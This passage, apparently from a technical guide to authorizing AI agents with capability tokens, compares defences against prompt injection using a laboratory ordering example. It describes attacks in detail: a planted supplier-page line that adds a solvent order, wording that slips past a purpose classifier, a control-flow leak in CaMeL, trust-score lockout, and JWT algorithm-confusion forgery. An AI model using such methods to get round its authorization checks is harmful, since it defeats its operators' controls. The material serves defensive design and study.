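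The fingerprint is also optional in the token, but an enforcement point that checks fingerprints must refuse any token without one. A token without a fingerprint could therefore work at one service and fail at another, so a specification should require the fingerprint.

### Putting the purpose in the token

In *SentinelAgent*, every token states its own purpose, both as text and as a vector of numbers. The root token states the user's original goal, and each later token states the subtask that it was issued for. A central service, which is not a language model, signs each token and enforces seven properties. Six are exact:

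- A child token grants no more than its parent.
- It keeps all of the original policy rules.
- An auditor can trace it back to the person who started the chain.
- After a violation, the system limits how much more the agents can do.
- Agents can make only the calls on a list.
- They can return only the types of output on a list.

The seventh property is that each subtask still serves the original goal. Three steps check this, and none of them uses the vector. A filter first rejects subtasks that contain words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then classifies whether the subtask contradicts the goal. If the model finds a contradiction, a final rule overrides that result when the subtask contains a harmless word such as "verify" and no forbidden ones. An attacker can therefore get past the model by including a harmless word and avoiding the forbidden ones.

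The benchmark has 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Purpose, with an untrained model | 20 of 150 |
| Permitted calls | 130 of 150 |
| Permitted types of output | 20 of 150 |
| Permitted calls and types of output | 150 of 150 |
| All three | 150 of 150 |

No combination blocked a legitimate request, but adding the purpose check did not increase the total. The paper also reports that the purpose check caught 88.3 per cent of the attacks after training on 190 government examples. No whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure seems to come from a separate test on the training examples. When attackers carefully reworded their requests, the purpose check caught 3 of 23 attacks.

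The perfect score is little evidence that the defence would solve the laboratory's problem, because the same person wrote the defence and the benchmark, and designed each type of attack so that one of the three checks could catch it. The solvent order uses a permitted call, returns an ordinary receipt and fits the goal "order laboratory supplies", and the paper acknowledges that an attack with all three features would succeed.

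### Why wishes resist formal definition

The paper lists eight instructions that each have a harmless and a harmful reading. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", for example, could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. The words are the same in both cases, so no check based on the words alone can permit one and refuse the other. The paper also draws an analogy to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do, but its argument does not depend on the analogy.

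A model can also lose meaning when it translates an instruction that seems clear into a rule. In one PAuth task, a user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The compiled rule finds the first recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund to whoever sent it. The bank's records do not show who is a friend, so if a stranger had also paid in 10.00, the rule could send the refund to the stranger.

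A specification can support a proof that every accepted order matches the compiled rules, but not that the rules match the manager's text or that the text expresses what the manager wants. The list of assumptions should include these last two claims and name the person responsible for checking each.

### Asking where an argument came from

Another remedy leaves the task loosely defined and checks where the values in a request came from. Much of this work starts from CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes its design. One model reads the user's request and writes a program, but never reads untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of each value and can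 refuse a sensitive call whose arguments came from the wrong source.

CaMeL uses the word "capabilities" for the labels it attaches to values, but these are not capabilities in the sense used here, because holding one does not give anyone the right to act.

In the laboratory, the first model would write the program before anyone opened supplier A's page, so the planted line could not add an order. It could still influence a value, such as the product name, if the program took that value from the page. The value would then carry a label identifying the page as its source, and the interpreter could refuse the order.

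These policies also block legitimate work, because many ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, require passing untrusted data to a sensitive call. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 of 48 with them on.

### Seven conditions for a token

AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system with the strict narrowing order, checks origins when it issues a token for a call, without changing the agent's design. Its policy engine applies seven conditions in order, all of which must hold.

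| Condition | In the laboratory |
|---|---|
| The agent is not in a sandbox | Earlier violations have not cost the buying agent all its rights |
| The tool is in the policy's catalogue | The policy lists place_order |
| Protected arguments have an acceptable origin | The product appears in the manager's instruction |
| The declared purpose is on the tool's list | The agent declares "restock supplies" |
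| The agent's trust score is high enough | The score is at least 0.8 |
| The agent holds any tokens that must come first | It has a valid token for searching the catalogue |
| The new token completes no forbidden combination | It does not hold a token to read confidential files as well |

The agent's model supplies the declared purpose, so a deceived agent can simply declare an acceptable one. The third condition does most of the work against the solvent order. The author of the policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, and others as untrusted, such as free text on web pages. AgentCap records the values that each source supplied. In symbols, a request passes if

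for every protected argument *v*, there is a source *u* such that trusted(*u*) and *v* ∈ values(*u*)

"Solvent" appears only on the supplier's page, so the engine refuses the token. But the rule can also allow unintended orders and refuse intended ones. If the manager writes "buy gloves, we have enough solvent", the word appears in a trusted source and the order for solvent passes. If the manager writes only "restock the usual supplies", the engine refuses the order for gloves too, unless the policy trusts another source that mentions them, such as the laboratory's stock list.

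The trust score can also help an attacker. In the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes one hundredth of the gap to 1. The example policy for banking requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refused request lowers the score to 0.56 and blocks payments until the agent has had 79 normal outcomes. An attacker who plants one sentence that provokes a refused request could therefore stop an agent from paying anyone for the rest of the day.

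Forbidden combinations stop an agent from holding two rights that are dangerous together, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company. An analysis tool checks the whole policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold another right first and a second rule forbade holding both.

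### How well AgentCap worked

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two models on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task despite them.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With it | Task success without AgentCap | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
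| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When nobody attacked, task success fell by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points.

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance. The policies were frozen before the runs and included no rules against particular attacks. But they were written by hand from the descriptions of the tools and the user tasks, and a real deployment will involve tasks that its policy's author did not foresee. None of the attackers adapted to the defence.

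No attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded under these policies, probably in part because of the model itself. With the same policies, some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because an argument was left unprotected or a field had no label. Others succeeded because they only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

Having a model write the policy avoids the manual work but seems to make agents less useful. The paper compares AgentCap with Progent, which has the agent's own model generate a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents completed only 59.6 per cent of the attacked tasks, compared with 74.9 per cent under AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate values that the model had failed to include.

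In AgentCap, the software between the agent and its tools observes where each value came from. An ordering service at another company cannot observe this, so it has to trust the laboratory's software. PAuth's signed envelopes remove the need for that trust, but only if the services that supply the values sign them.

### Controlling where information goes

Two permitted actions can also be harmful together. Suppose the price-checking agent is allowed to read supplier A's confidential prices and to search a catalogue whose search log supplier B can read. An attacker plants an instruction to include the prices in the next search. The agent is allowed to perform both actions, but it should not put the prices in the search.

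*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to prevent such flows. The agent writes its actions as a Scala program, and the compiler checks the program before it runs. A capability here is a variable that refers to a resource, such as a file or a network connection. As in other capability systems, the program cannot forge a capability and can act on the resource only through it. In Scala, the type of every value also lists the capabilities the value retains.

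```
val prices: Classified[String] = readClassified("prices-A.txt")

prices.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
prices.map(text => { log.write(text); text })    // rejected
```

`Classified` is a wrapper that hides its contents, and printing it for the agent produces only asterisks. The `map` method applies a function to the hidden text, but it accepts only functions that retain no capabilities. The first function just counts characters. The second uses `log`, a capability to write to a file, so its type is `String ->{log} String` and the compiler rejects it. If the search tool were also a capability, the compiler would also reject a function that searched for the hidden prices. Results stay inside the wrapper, and a separate trusted model can summarise the hidden text without showing it to the agent.

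The types also limit how long a capability lasts. A program gets access to files for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any block that returns a value still holding that access. The right therefore ends with the block, and no clock or revocation list is needed to end it.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, 120 with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Claude's completion rate was 99 per cent with the wrapper and 83 per cent without, and MiniMax's was 90 per cent with it and 88 per cent without.

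Writing typed programs also had little effect on general ability. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. The results against CaMeL on AgentDojo are more uneven than the paper's description, "comparable", suggests. With o4-mini-high, the paper's system completed 53 per cent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81 per cent, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro it completed 64 per cent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 per cent.

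This method does not stop the solvent order, because if a program has the capability to place orders, the compiler accepts an order for solvent like any other. It also does not cover information that leaks through timing, or commands that run outside Scala.

### Noninterference

The tracking itself can have holes, and Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL. Adapted to the laboratory, it looks like this:

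```
low = True
tmp = True
if price < 50:  tmp = False
if tmp:         low = False
if low:         send_email("supplier B", "low price")
```

If the confidential price is below 50, the third line marks `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so CaMeL never marks `low` as secret, and the email goes out. If the price is 50 or more, `low` becomes false and no email goes out. Supplier B therefore learns whether the price is below 50. CaMeL's retry loop also runs outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could repeat this kind of trick to extract the secret one bit at a time.

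*Noninterference* rules out such leaks by definition. It requires two runs to look the same to an observer if they differ only in what that observer is not allowed to see. An integrity version protects against planted text by requiring everything with a trusted label to be the same in two runs that differ only in untrusted input.

Language models choose their words at random, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead of single results. A run may also stop early, for instance when a check fails. Let *x* ~ₘ *y* mean that the starting points *x* and *y* look the same to an observer at level *m*, and let ⟦*x*⟧ₘ give the probability of each result as that observer sees it. Their theorem is

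*x* ~ₘ *y* ⇒ ⟦*x*⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*y*⟧ₘ

The symbol ⌣ means that the two are compatible. They are compatible if the larger of each result's two probabilities, summed over all results, is at most 1. Suppose the agent, when given a clean page, orders gloves with probability 0.9 and masks with probability 0.1.

| With the planted page | Sum of the larger probabilities | Compatible with the clean page? |
|---|---|---|
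| Gloves 0.6, masks 0.1, stops early 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | Yes |
| Gloves 0.5, solvent 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | No |

If `place_order` accepts only trusted arguments, planted text can stop the agent from ordering but cannot make it order solvent. When both runs always finish, compatible probabilities are equal.

Garby and colleagues proved this in Lean for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, including programs that a model writes during the run. LLMbda closes the hole in CaMeL by halting a run if code that depends on a secret tries to change something public. The theorem holds only if developers label each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

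Strict noninterference would also stop the buying agent from choosing a supplier by price, since the prices come from untrusted pages. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that marks a value as trusted. If the program endorses only the choice between A and B, the page can influence only one bit of the order. Endorsing the whole page would again allow it to add the solvent to the order. The theorem for secrets holds in both cases, because endorsement weakens only the protection against untrusted input.

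On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so only the remaining third tested the labels much. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

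### Choosing a remedy

| | Task-fitted grant | Origin check | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PAuth | AgentCap | Scala types, LLMbda |
| Does it stop the solvent order? | Yes, if the task names the product and the manager rejects the query | Yes, if the policy protects the product argument | Only if the ordering tool requires trusted arguments |
| Does it keep confidential prices secret? | Only if every outgoing call goes through the check | Partly, by forbidding combinations of rights | Yes, apart from leaks such as timing |
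| Main cost | A model call by every service for each task, and questions about vague tasks | Some legitimate requests fail | Agents must write programs in a special language |
| Who writes the policy? | The manager, by describing the task precisely | The developer of each application | The developers of the tools, who label sources and add checks |

All three need little computation. AgentCap issues a token in under a tenth of a millisecond, and the Scala compiler checks a typical program in less than a second. They differ more in how much human work they require. The Scala system needs a shared library of about 1,000 lines, plus a few hundred lines for each new domain. PAuth needs hardly any preparation, but it depends on the manager to write a precise task every time.

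The laboratory should start by naming the product in T1 whenever the coordinator knows it. An origin check on the product would help with open-ended requests, and the manager could keep a trusted stock list for this check to use. Information-flow control is worth the extra work if the agents read confidential prices.

None of this helps if the manager tells the agent to buy whatever supplier A recommends. The supplier's page then becomes part of the instruction, and anyone who can edit the page can choose the goods. T1 still limits the damage to 200 dollars per order, and the budget limits it to 500 dollars in total.

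## Proving the specification and testing code against it

The limits of $200 per order and $500 in total protect the laboratory only if the specification implies them and the ordering service's code follows the specification. A short proof can show that the specification implies the limits, but showing that the code follows the specification takes a much longer proof or thorough tests.

### Six theorems for a finished specification

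In the table, accept(*r*, *t*) means that the enforcement point accepted request *r* with token *t*, and root(*t*) is the first token in chain(*t*). The letter *δ* stands for the maximum age of the service's copy of the revocation record, and *ε* for the largest difference between the clocks involved.

| Theorem | Formal line | Plain line |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery | accept(*r*, *t*) ⇒ holder(*t*) signed *r*, and issuer(*u*) signed *u* for every *u* in chain(*t*) | Nobody can make a token or a request in somebody else's name |
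| No amplification | accept(*r*, *t*) ⇒ *r* ∈ C(root(*t*)) | No accepted order goes beyond what the manager granted |
| Traceability | *e* ∈ log ⇒ issuer(root(token(*e*))) ∈ trusted | Every order leads back to a grant by a trusted root issuer |
| Complete mediation | effect *e* happens in state *s* ⇒ decide(*s*, request(*e*)) = permit | No route to the purchasing account avoids the check |
| Bounded revocation | *u* ∈ chain(*t*), *u* revoked at *τ*ᵣ, accept(*r*, *t*) at *τ* ⇒ *τ* ≤ *τ*ᵣ + *δ* + *ε* | A withdrawn token and everything derived from it stop working within a stated time |
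| Budget conservation | confirmed(*t*₀) + uncertain(*t*₀) ≤ limit(*t*₀) | The agents together never spend more than the root token allows |

In the last row, uncertain(*t*₀) is the most that orders with an unknown outcome could cost.

The theorems rest on different assumptions. The forgery theorem assumes that nobody has stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. Complete mediation depends on every program that can reach the account, including the web form for staff, so no token format can guarantee it.

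An enforcement point that refused every request would satisfy all six, so a specification also needs theorems that certain requests will be accepted. For the laboratory, one might be that a 150-dollar order from supplier A under T1 is accepted at 11:00 if 500 dollars remain. This theorem would fail if "delivery_day" were mistakenly added to T1 under Niyikiza's closed-world rule, because the token would still be safe but would permit no orders.

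The list also leaves out what an agent can learn by combining the results of several permitted reads. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization, alongside enforcement at run time.

### Proving no amplification by induction

Suppose the enforcement point accepted a request *r* with the chain *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ after testing *r* against the last token and running the checker on each token after *t*₀ and its parent. Suppose also that the checker is sound, meaning that C(*t′*) ⊆ C(*t*) whenever it accepts *t′* as a child of *t*. The claim is that C(*t*ₖ) ⊆ C(*t*₀) for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

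- **Base case.** For *k* = 0, both sides are the same set.
- **Induction step.** Assume that C(*t*ₖ) ⊆ C(*t*₀). The checker accepted *t*ₖ₊₁ as a child of *t*ₖ, so C(*t*ₖ₊₁) ⊆ C(*t*ₖ). Therefore C(*t*ₖ₊₁) ⊆ C(*t*₀).
- **Conclusion.** The request belongs to C(*t*ₙ), so it belongs to C(*t*₀).

This proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the soundness of the checker. Proving soundness for the rules in Niyikiza's draft takes longer. An order that T1 permits has exactly the arguments that T1 lists, and each value meets T1's constraint. The checker has confirmed that T0 lists the same arguments and that each constraint in T1 is at least as narrow as the one in T0. The order therefore meets T0's constraints too.

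Whether one constraint is at least as narrow as another needs a separate argument for each permitted pair of types. For two ranges and an amount *v* that the child permits, it is

parent's minimum ≤ child's minimum ≤ *v* ≤ child's maximum ≤ parent's maximum

The types `all` and `any` contain other constraints, so they need a second induction, on the depth of nesting. For `all`, suppose *v* meets every clause in the child. For each parent clause, some child clause is at least as narrow. Since *v* meets that child clause, it also meets the parent clause.

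That argument never uses the rule that each parent clause must have its own partner, so the rule isn't needed for soundness. Writing out a proof often reveals such unneeded rules in a specification.

Niyikiza uses induction to save the enforcement point a check. No token may last longer than a fixed maximum, which for the laboratory might be ten hours. The service tests this only for T0, because for every later token *t*

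expiry(*t*) ≤ expiry(T0) ≤ issued(T0) + 10 hours ≤ issued(*t*) + 10 hours

The last step relies on the rule that a child's issue time cannot be earlier than its parent's. If a programmer left that rule out because it looked unimportant, an agent could date a token 06:00 and let it run for twelve hours, until 18:00, and no other check would catch it.

### Matching tools to questions

| Question | Tools | What they do |
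|---|---|---|
| Can the checker accept a wider child? | Alloy, Z3 | Alloy tries every case up to a chosen size; Z3 solves formulas about numbers of any size |
| Can simultaneous orders or a crash break the budget? | TLA+ | A program explores every possible order of events in a small system |
| Can somebody who controls the network get a false order accepted? | Tamarin, ProVerif | They look for an attack, or prove that none exists in the model |
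| Does a theorem hold for every chain and every history? | Lean, Isabelle | A person or a language model writes the proof, and the program checks each step |

Zhu and Wang used TLA+ in this way for budgets, and Santos-Grueiro used Lean for commit-time checks.

Each tool checks a simplified model of the system, and errors can go undetected where the models don't match. A Tamarin model of the laboratory might treat an order's arguments as one sealed message, while a TLA+ model of the budget might assume that every order has exactly one amount. Both models could pass even if the signature library and the budget code interpreted an order with two "amount" fields differently. Somebody has to check that the models describe the same system.

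### What "no counterexample up to size 8" establishes

Formal verification of the comparison rules in Niyikiza's draft is unfinished. It combines Alloy for constraints on sets, Z3 for numeric and structural constraints, and random tests of the Rust program. So far, bounded model checking has reportedly found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. Niyikiza says the combination is intended to provide "evidence toward monotonicity", which is a fair description.

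The search covers every case within those sizes. Eight suppliers have 256 possible subsets, so `one_of` alone has 65,536 combinations of a parent list and a child list, more than an ordinary test suite would cover.

The result extends to larger sizes only if every large counterexample can be cut down to a small one. For `one_of`, suppose the checker wrongly accepted a child in a case with a thousand suppliers, and the child permits some supplier *v* that the parent does not. If the checker still accepts the child after every supplier except *v* is deleted from both lists, *v* is still a counterexample, and a search with one supplier would have found the error. For two ranges, only the order of five numbers matters (the four limits and the amount), so eight values are again enough. An argument like this turns the bounded search into a full proof for that rule.

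The draft reports the search but doesn't argue that the result extends to larger cases, and nested constraints need that argument. Its recommended defaults allow 64 constraints on a tool and 32 levels of nesting, far more than the search covered. The rules are probably sound because of the induction on nesting depth, which covers these larger cases, rather than because of the search.

The search also covers only the rules, not the code. Many programs store numbers in a format that cannot represent 9,007,199,254,740,993 and rounds it to a number ending in 992. A checker written that way could accept a limit that is too high by one. A search over eight small values would not reveal this fault, nor would it reveal a program that silently drops the ninth clause of a constraint. The random tests of the Rust program are meant to catch such faults.

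### An attacker who controls the network

Tamarin and ProVerif usually assume perfect cryptography, so nobody can sign without the key, and a *Dolev–Yao attacker*, who can read, block, alter and repeat every message and build new messages from anything learned. If the laboratory's specification did not require the service to remember request identifiers, a suitable model would reveal the repeated glove order as an attack.

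*AITH* (Chen, 2026) reports proofs of this kind for a delegation protocol between people and agents. A person signs one long-lived certificate with ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A six-part check then compares each operation with the certificate's limits. No operation needs a new signature, so the check can handle 4.7 million operations a second. The protocol pushes revocations to the services that need them within one second. Tamarin verified the protocol's five security theorems against a Dolev–Yao attacker.

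A Dolev–Yao attacker can block every message, including a revocation, so the one-second bound can hold against that attacker only if services stop work when messages stop arriving. Otherwise, the bound depends on the network delivering messages. Without a signature on each operation, something else must protect the path between the agent and the check, or an attacker on that path could insert operations. The proofs assume perfect cryptography, so they do not cover mistakes in the code for ML-DSA-87.

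Chen provides the formal model on request, and a reviewer needs it to know exactly what the theorems assume. Chen also used several AI models to audit the protocol in five rounds, which led to fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. A reviewer should ask whether the Tamarin model describes the protocol before or after those fixes.

### Proofs about operating systems and processors

The strongest precedents come from systems that keep capabilities in protected memory. In 2000, Shapiro and Weber proved that EROS, a capability-based operating system, can *confine* a program whose initial capabilities pass a few checks. A confined program can send out data and rights only through authorised channels. The proof concerns a model of EROS, and Sewell, Winwood and colleagues point out in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that it has no formal connection to the code.

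It does not apply to tokens either. Shapiro (2005) explains in *Confinement with endogenous verification* that only a system with protected capabilities can confine them, because cryptographic capabilities can leak like any other data. The laboratory therefore cannot prove that T1 will not leak.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel in which programs can act only through capabilities. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, 2008) uses Isabelle to analyse a version of the take-grant model without the take rule. It proves that if a group of connected programs starts with at most a given authority over an existing object, no sequence of commands can raise the group's authority above that limit.

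The proof resembles the one for token chains. It first shows, command by command, that no single command can increase the group's authority. Only granting and creating need much thought. Induction then extends the result to any sequence of commands.

Elkaduwe and colleagues checked their proof by machine, which forced them to write down conditions that earlier proofs with diagrams had left implicit. One is that no capability may refer to an object that does not exist yet, because its holder would gain a right as soon as somebody created the object. The same problem arises with tokens. If T0 named a tool "return_goods" that the ordering service had not built yet, the coordinator would gain a new right on the day the service launched it, whatever the tool did.

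This proof is also about a model. Elkaduwe and colleagues hoped to connect it to the kernel's code later, but a reply in the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts [MILS Architecture]* describes the take-grant files as disconnected from the other seL4 proofs and "more a conceptual exploration".

In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved two properties of the seL4 kernel. *Integrity* means that a program can change only what a stated policy lets it change. *Authority confinement* means that a program's rights stay within that policy. They proved both for a detailed model of the kernel, and the results also apply to its C code because an earlier proof showed that the code follows this model.

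Two earlier attempts to connect the code directly to the take-grant model failed because one kernel call does the work of several take-grant steps. A capability may move or disappear partway through a call, so that the next step's precondition no longer holds. A token specification can avoid this problem by making each of its moves match one step in the code. For example, if the ordering service checks the balance and writes to the log in one transaction, invoke should be one move.

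The main example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. The router inside it runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code that nobody will verify. The theorem limits what the router can do whatever that code contains, so nobody has to examine it. The theorem does not apply to the small program that sets up the router. That program has access to both networks, so somebody has to verify it separately.

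The laboratory is in much the same position. Nobody can verify the buying agent's language model, but the six theorems do not require anyone to. The coordinator is more like the setup program, since any claim narrower than T0 depends on the coordinator's behavior. The seL4 theorem is also strict about this, because two programs count as one under it if either can pass capabilities to the other.

CHERI is a processor design whose hardware protects capabilities. Nienhuis and colleagues proved in 2020 that running code cannot gain capabilities beyond those it can already reach, until control passes to another protection domain. The proof covers a description of the instruction set that is complete enough to boot an operating system. It does not cover the circuits of any particular chip, but engineers can use the same description to test them.

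### What proofs cost

Proofs about code have taken a lot of work. The original verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years. With that in place, the two access-control properties needed only about 10 person-months and 10,500 lines of Isabelle, according to Sewell and colleagues. Proofs also need upkeep. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that the seL4 team had kept its proofs current for almost a decade as the kernel changed.

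Newer tools have reduced the effort. Chen and Li (2025) describe Atmosphere, a capability-based kernel in Rust with a proof that its code follows its specification. Writing and verifying the 6,000 lines of code took under 2.5 person-years, including 1.5 for verification. The proof has 3.32 lines for each line of code, and a laptop checks all of it in less than 20 seconds, so developers can rerun it after every change.

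Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs too, which should reduce the effort further. The value of such a proof depends on what it proves. For example, a token verifier could be proven never to crash with a memory error and still accept an 800-dollar order.

A verifier for token chains is far smaller than a kernel, so a full proof of its code looks feasible for a small team. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that writes it. But that program cannot check whether the theorem is the one the manager needed. People still have to read the theorem and its assumptions, where a mistake is now most likely to go unnoticed.

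### Testing code against the model

Even without a full proof, a team can test its code against the model. The developers of Cedar, the AWS policy language, wrote a model in Lean, proved theorems about it, and built a separate, faster program in Rust for everyday use. They then ran millions of random inputs through both, a method called *differential testing*. Any difference in the results meant that the program or the model was wrong. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had uncovered 4 bugs and random testing 21 more.

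If the laboratory generated tokens and orders at random, nearly all would fail the first signature check, and both programs would return "refuse" for the same reason. A better generator starts from a valid chain and a valid order, then changes one thing, such as the amount, the parent hash or the expiry time.

A specification should also come with *test vectors*, which are fixed inputs with the expected answers. Two organisations can use them to check whether their programs agree before any money is at stake. Niyikiza requires implementers to test every pair of parent and child constraint types. The nine types give 81 pairs, and adding a tenth would make 100.

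For each of the 19 pairs that can pass, the tests should include a child that is just narrow enough and, where one exists, a child that is just too wide. For the other 62, the best test is a child that the rules reject even though it allows nothing its parent doesn't, such as a range from 100 to 100 under `exact` 100, because a well-meaning programmer may well have written code that accepts it. Test vectors can also settle unclear points in the text, such as the draft's rule on endpoints.

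**Deliberate faults.** A test suite can pass because the code is right or because the tests are weak. To find out which, developers break the code on purpose and run the tests again, a method known as *mutation testing*. If a broken version passes, a test is missing. The laboratory could start with these faults:

| Fault | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|
| The checker swaps parent and child | A 500-dollar token derived from a 200-dollar one |
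| The checker skips constraint types it does not recognise | A token with an invented `weekday` constraint |
| The service skips the parent hash | T1 presented under U0, the second laboratory's token |
| The service reads the depth limit only from T0 | A helper's token that the buying agent derived from T1 |
| The service looks up a request identifier and records it in two separate steps | Two copies of the glove order sent at the same moment, repeated many times |
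| The service lets the token choose the signature algorithm | A forged T0, made as described below |

### When a token chooses its own signature check

Niyikiza's tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format in which a header field called "alg" names the signature algorithm. This field has caused security problems for years because anyone who writes a token, including an attacker, can choose its value. In the simplest attack, the attacker sets the field to "none", and a poorly written library accepts the token without a signature.

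A cleverer attack confuses two kinds of key. Suppose the manager signs with RSA, a public-key scheme, and the ordering service calls a library function with the token and the manager's public key:

1. The attacker obtains the manager's public key, which is no secret.
2. The attacker writes a root token for 50,000 dollars and sets "alg" to HS256, which is a form of HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons use.
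3. The attacker computes the HMAC with the text of the public key as the secret.
4. The library reads "HS256", treats the key it received as an HMAC secret, computes the same value and accepts the token.

The proof of no forgery is correct, but it assumes that the verifier checks an RSA signature, which the library did not do.

Niyikiza requires every enforcement point to keep a list of permitted algorithms that excludes HMAC and "none", and to confirm that the algorithm fits the key type. The enforcement point must apply these checks separately to each token in the chain and to the signed request, because one weakly signed token in the middle would be enough for an attack. The recommended list has ten algorithms.

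AIP permits only one signature algorithm, Ed25519, so a verifier cannot confuse it with another. Prakash acknowledges that this makes migration harder if quantum computers ever threaten Ed25519. For a new system, it seems safer to fix one algorithm for each version of the token format, because a later version can then replace the algorithm without letting the token's author choose it.

### Reviewing someone else's specification

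Some theorems are true only because their assumptions contain the conclusion. An obvious example is "agents never exceed their rights, assuming that enforcement points accept only requests within those rights". In practice the circularity is harder to see. It may be in a definition, such as one that defines a "valid token" as one that is narrower than its root.

*Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, a kernel that checks and records the actions of AI agents. The paper's first assumption is that the code "correctly implements the protocol described in this paper". This is harmless in a theorem about the protocol, but a claim about the running software would then take for granted that the code is correct, which is what a buyer would want to know. The paper lists machine-checked verification as future work. It also points out that Rust prevents many memory errors, but Rust does not stop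 a programmer from writing "less than" in a boundary check that needs "greater than".

Two tests expose most circular theorems. The first is to break the design on purpose, for example by removing the comparison between parent and child, and recheck the proof. If every step still works, the theorem does not depend on the design being correct. The second is to find one concrete run that satisfies all the assumptions, such as the 150-dollar glove order. If no such run exists, the assumptions contradict one another, and any statement follows from them.

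The rest of a review can follow this list:

- **Coverage.** Pick five awkward cases, such as an order that arrives two minutes after expiry or a supplier that never replies. The specification should give exactly one answer to each.
- **Object of each proof.** For every theorem, find out whether it covers the rules, a model of the system or the code that will run. "Formally verified" can mean any of these.
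- **Trusted components.** Look for a complete list, with the consequence if each one fails. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) is a good pattern. It trusts four components (the software that signs outputs, its private key, the registry of authorised deployers and the verifier), treats everything else as possibly hostile, and states what follows from each breach.
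- **Stored state.** Ask what the verifier must remember for each guarantee. In the same paper's design, a signed depth is enough to detect a shortened chain, but limiting how many children a token may have takes a counter for each parent. A design that promises such a limit with no stored state is probably mistaken.
- **Resource limits.** AIP's advanced policy profile stops evaluating after 1,000 iterations, and Niyikiza leaves the maximum size of a chain to each implementation. Two services with different limits can give different answers to the same request, so the specification should fix the limits or say how services agree on them.
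- **Useful work.** Check that at least one theorem or test requires the service to accept something.
- **Repeatability.** Somebody other than the author should be able to obtain the models, run the tools and get the same result.
- **Version.** Compare the date of the proofs with the date of the rules. A proof about last year's comparison rules does not cover a constraint type that somebody added in the spring.
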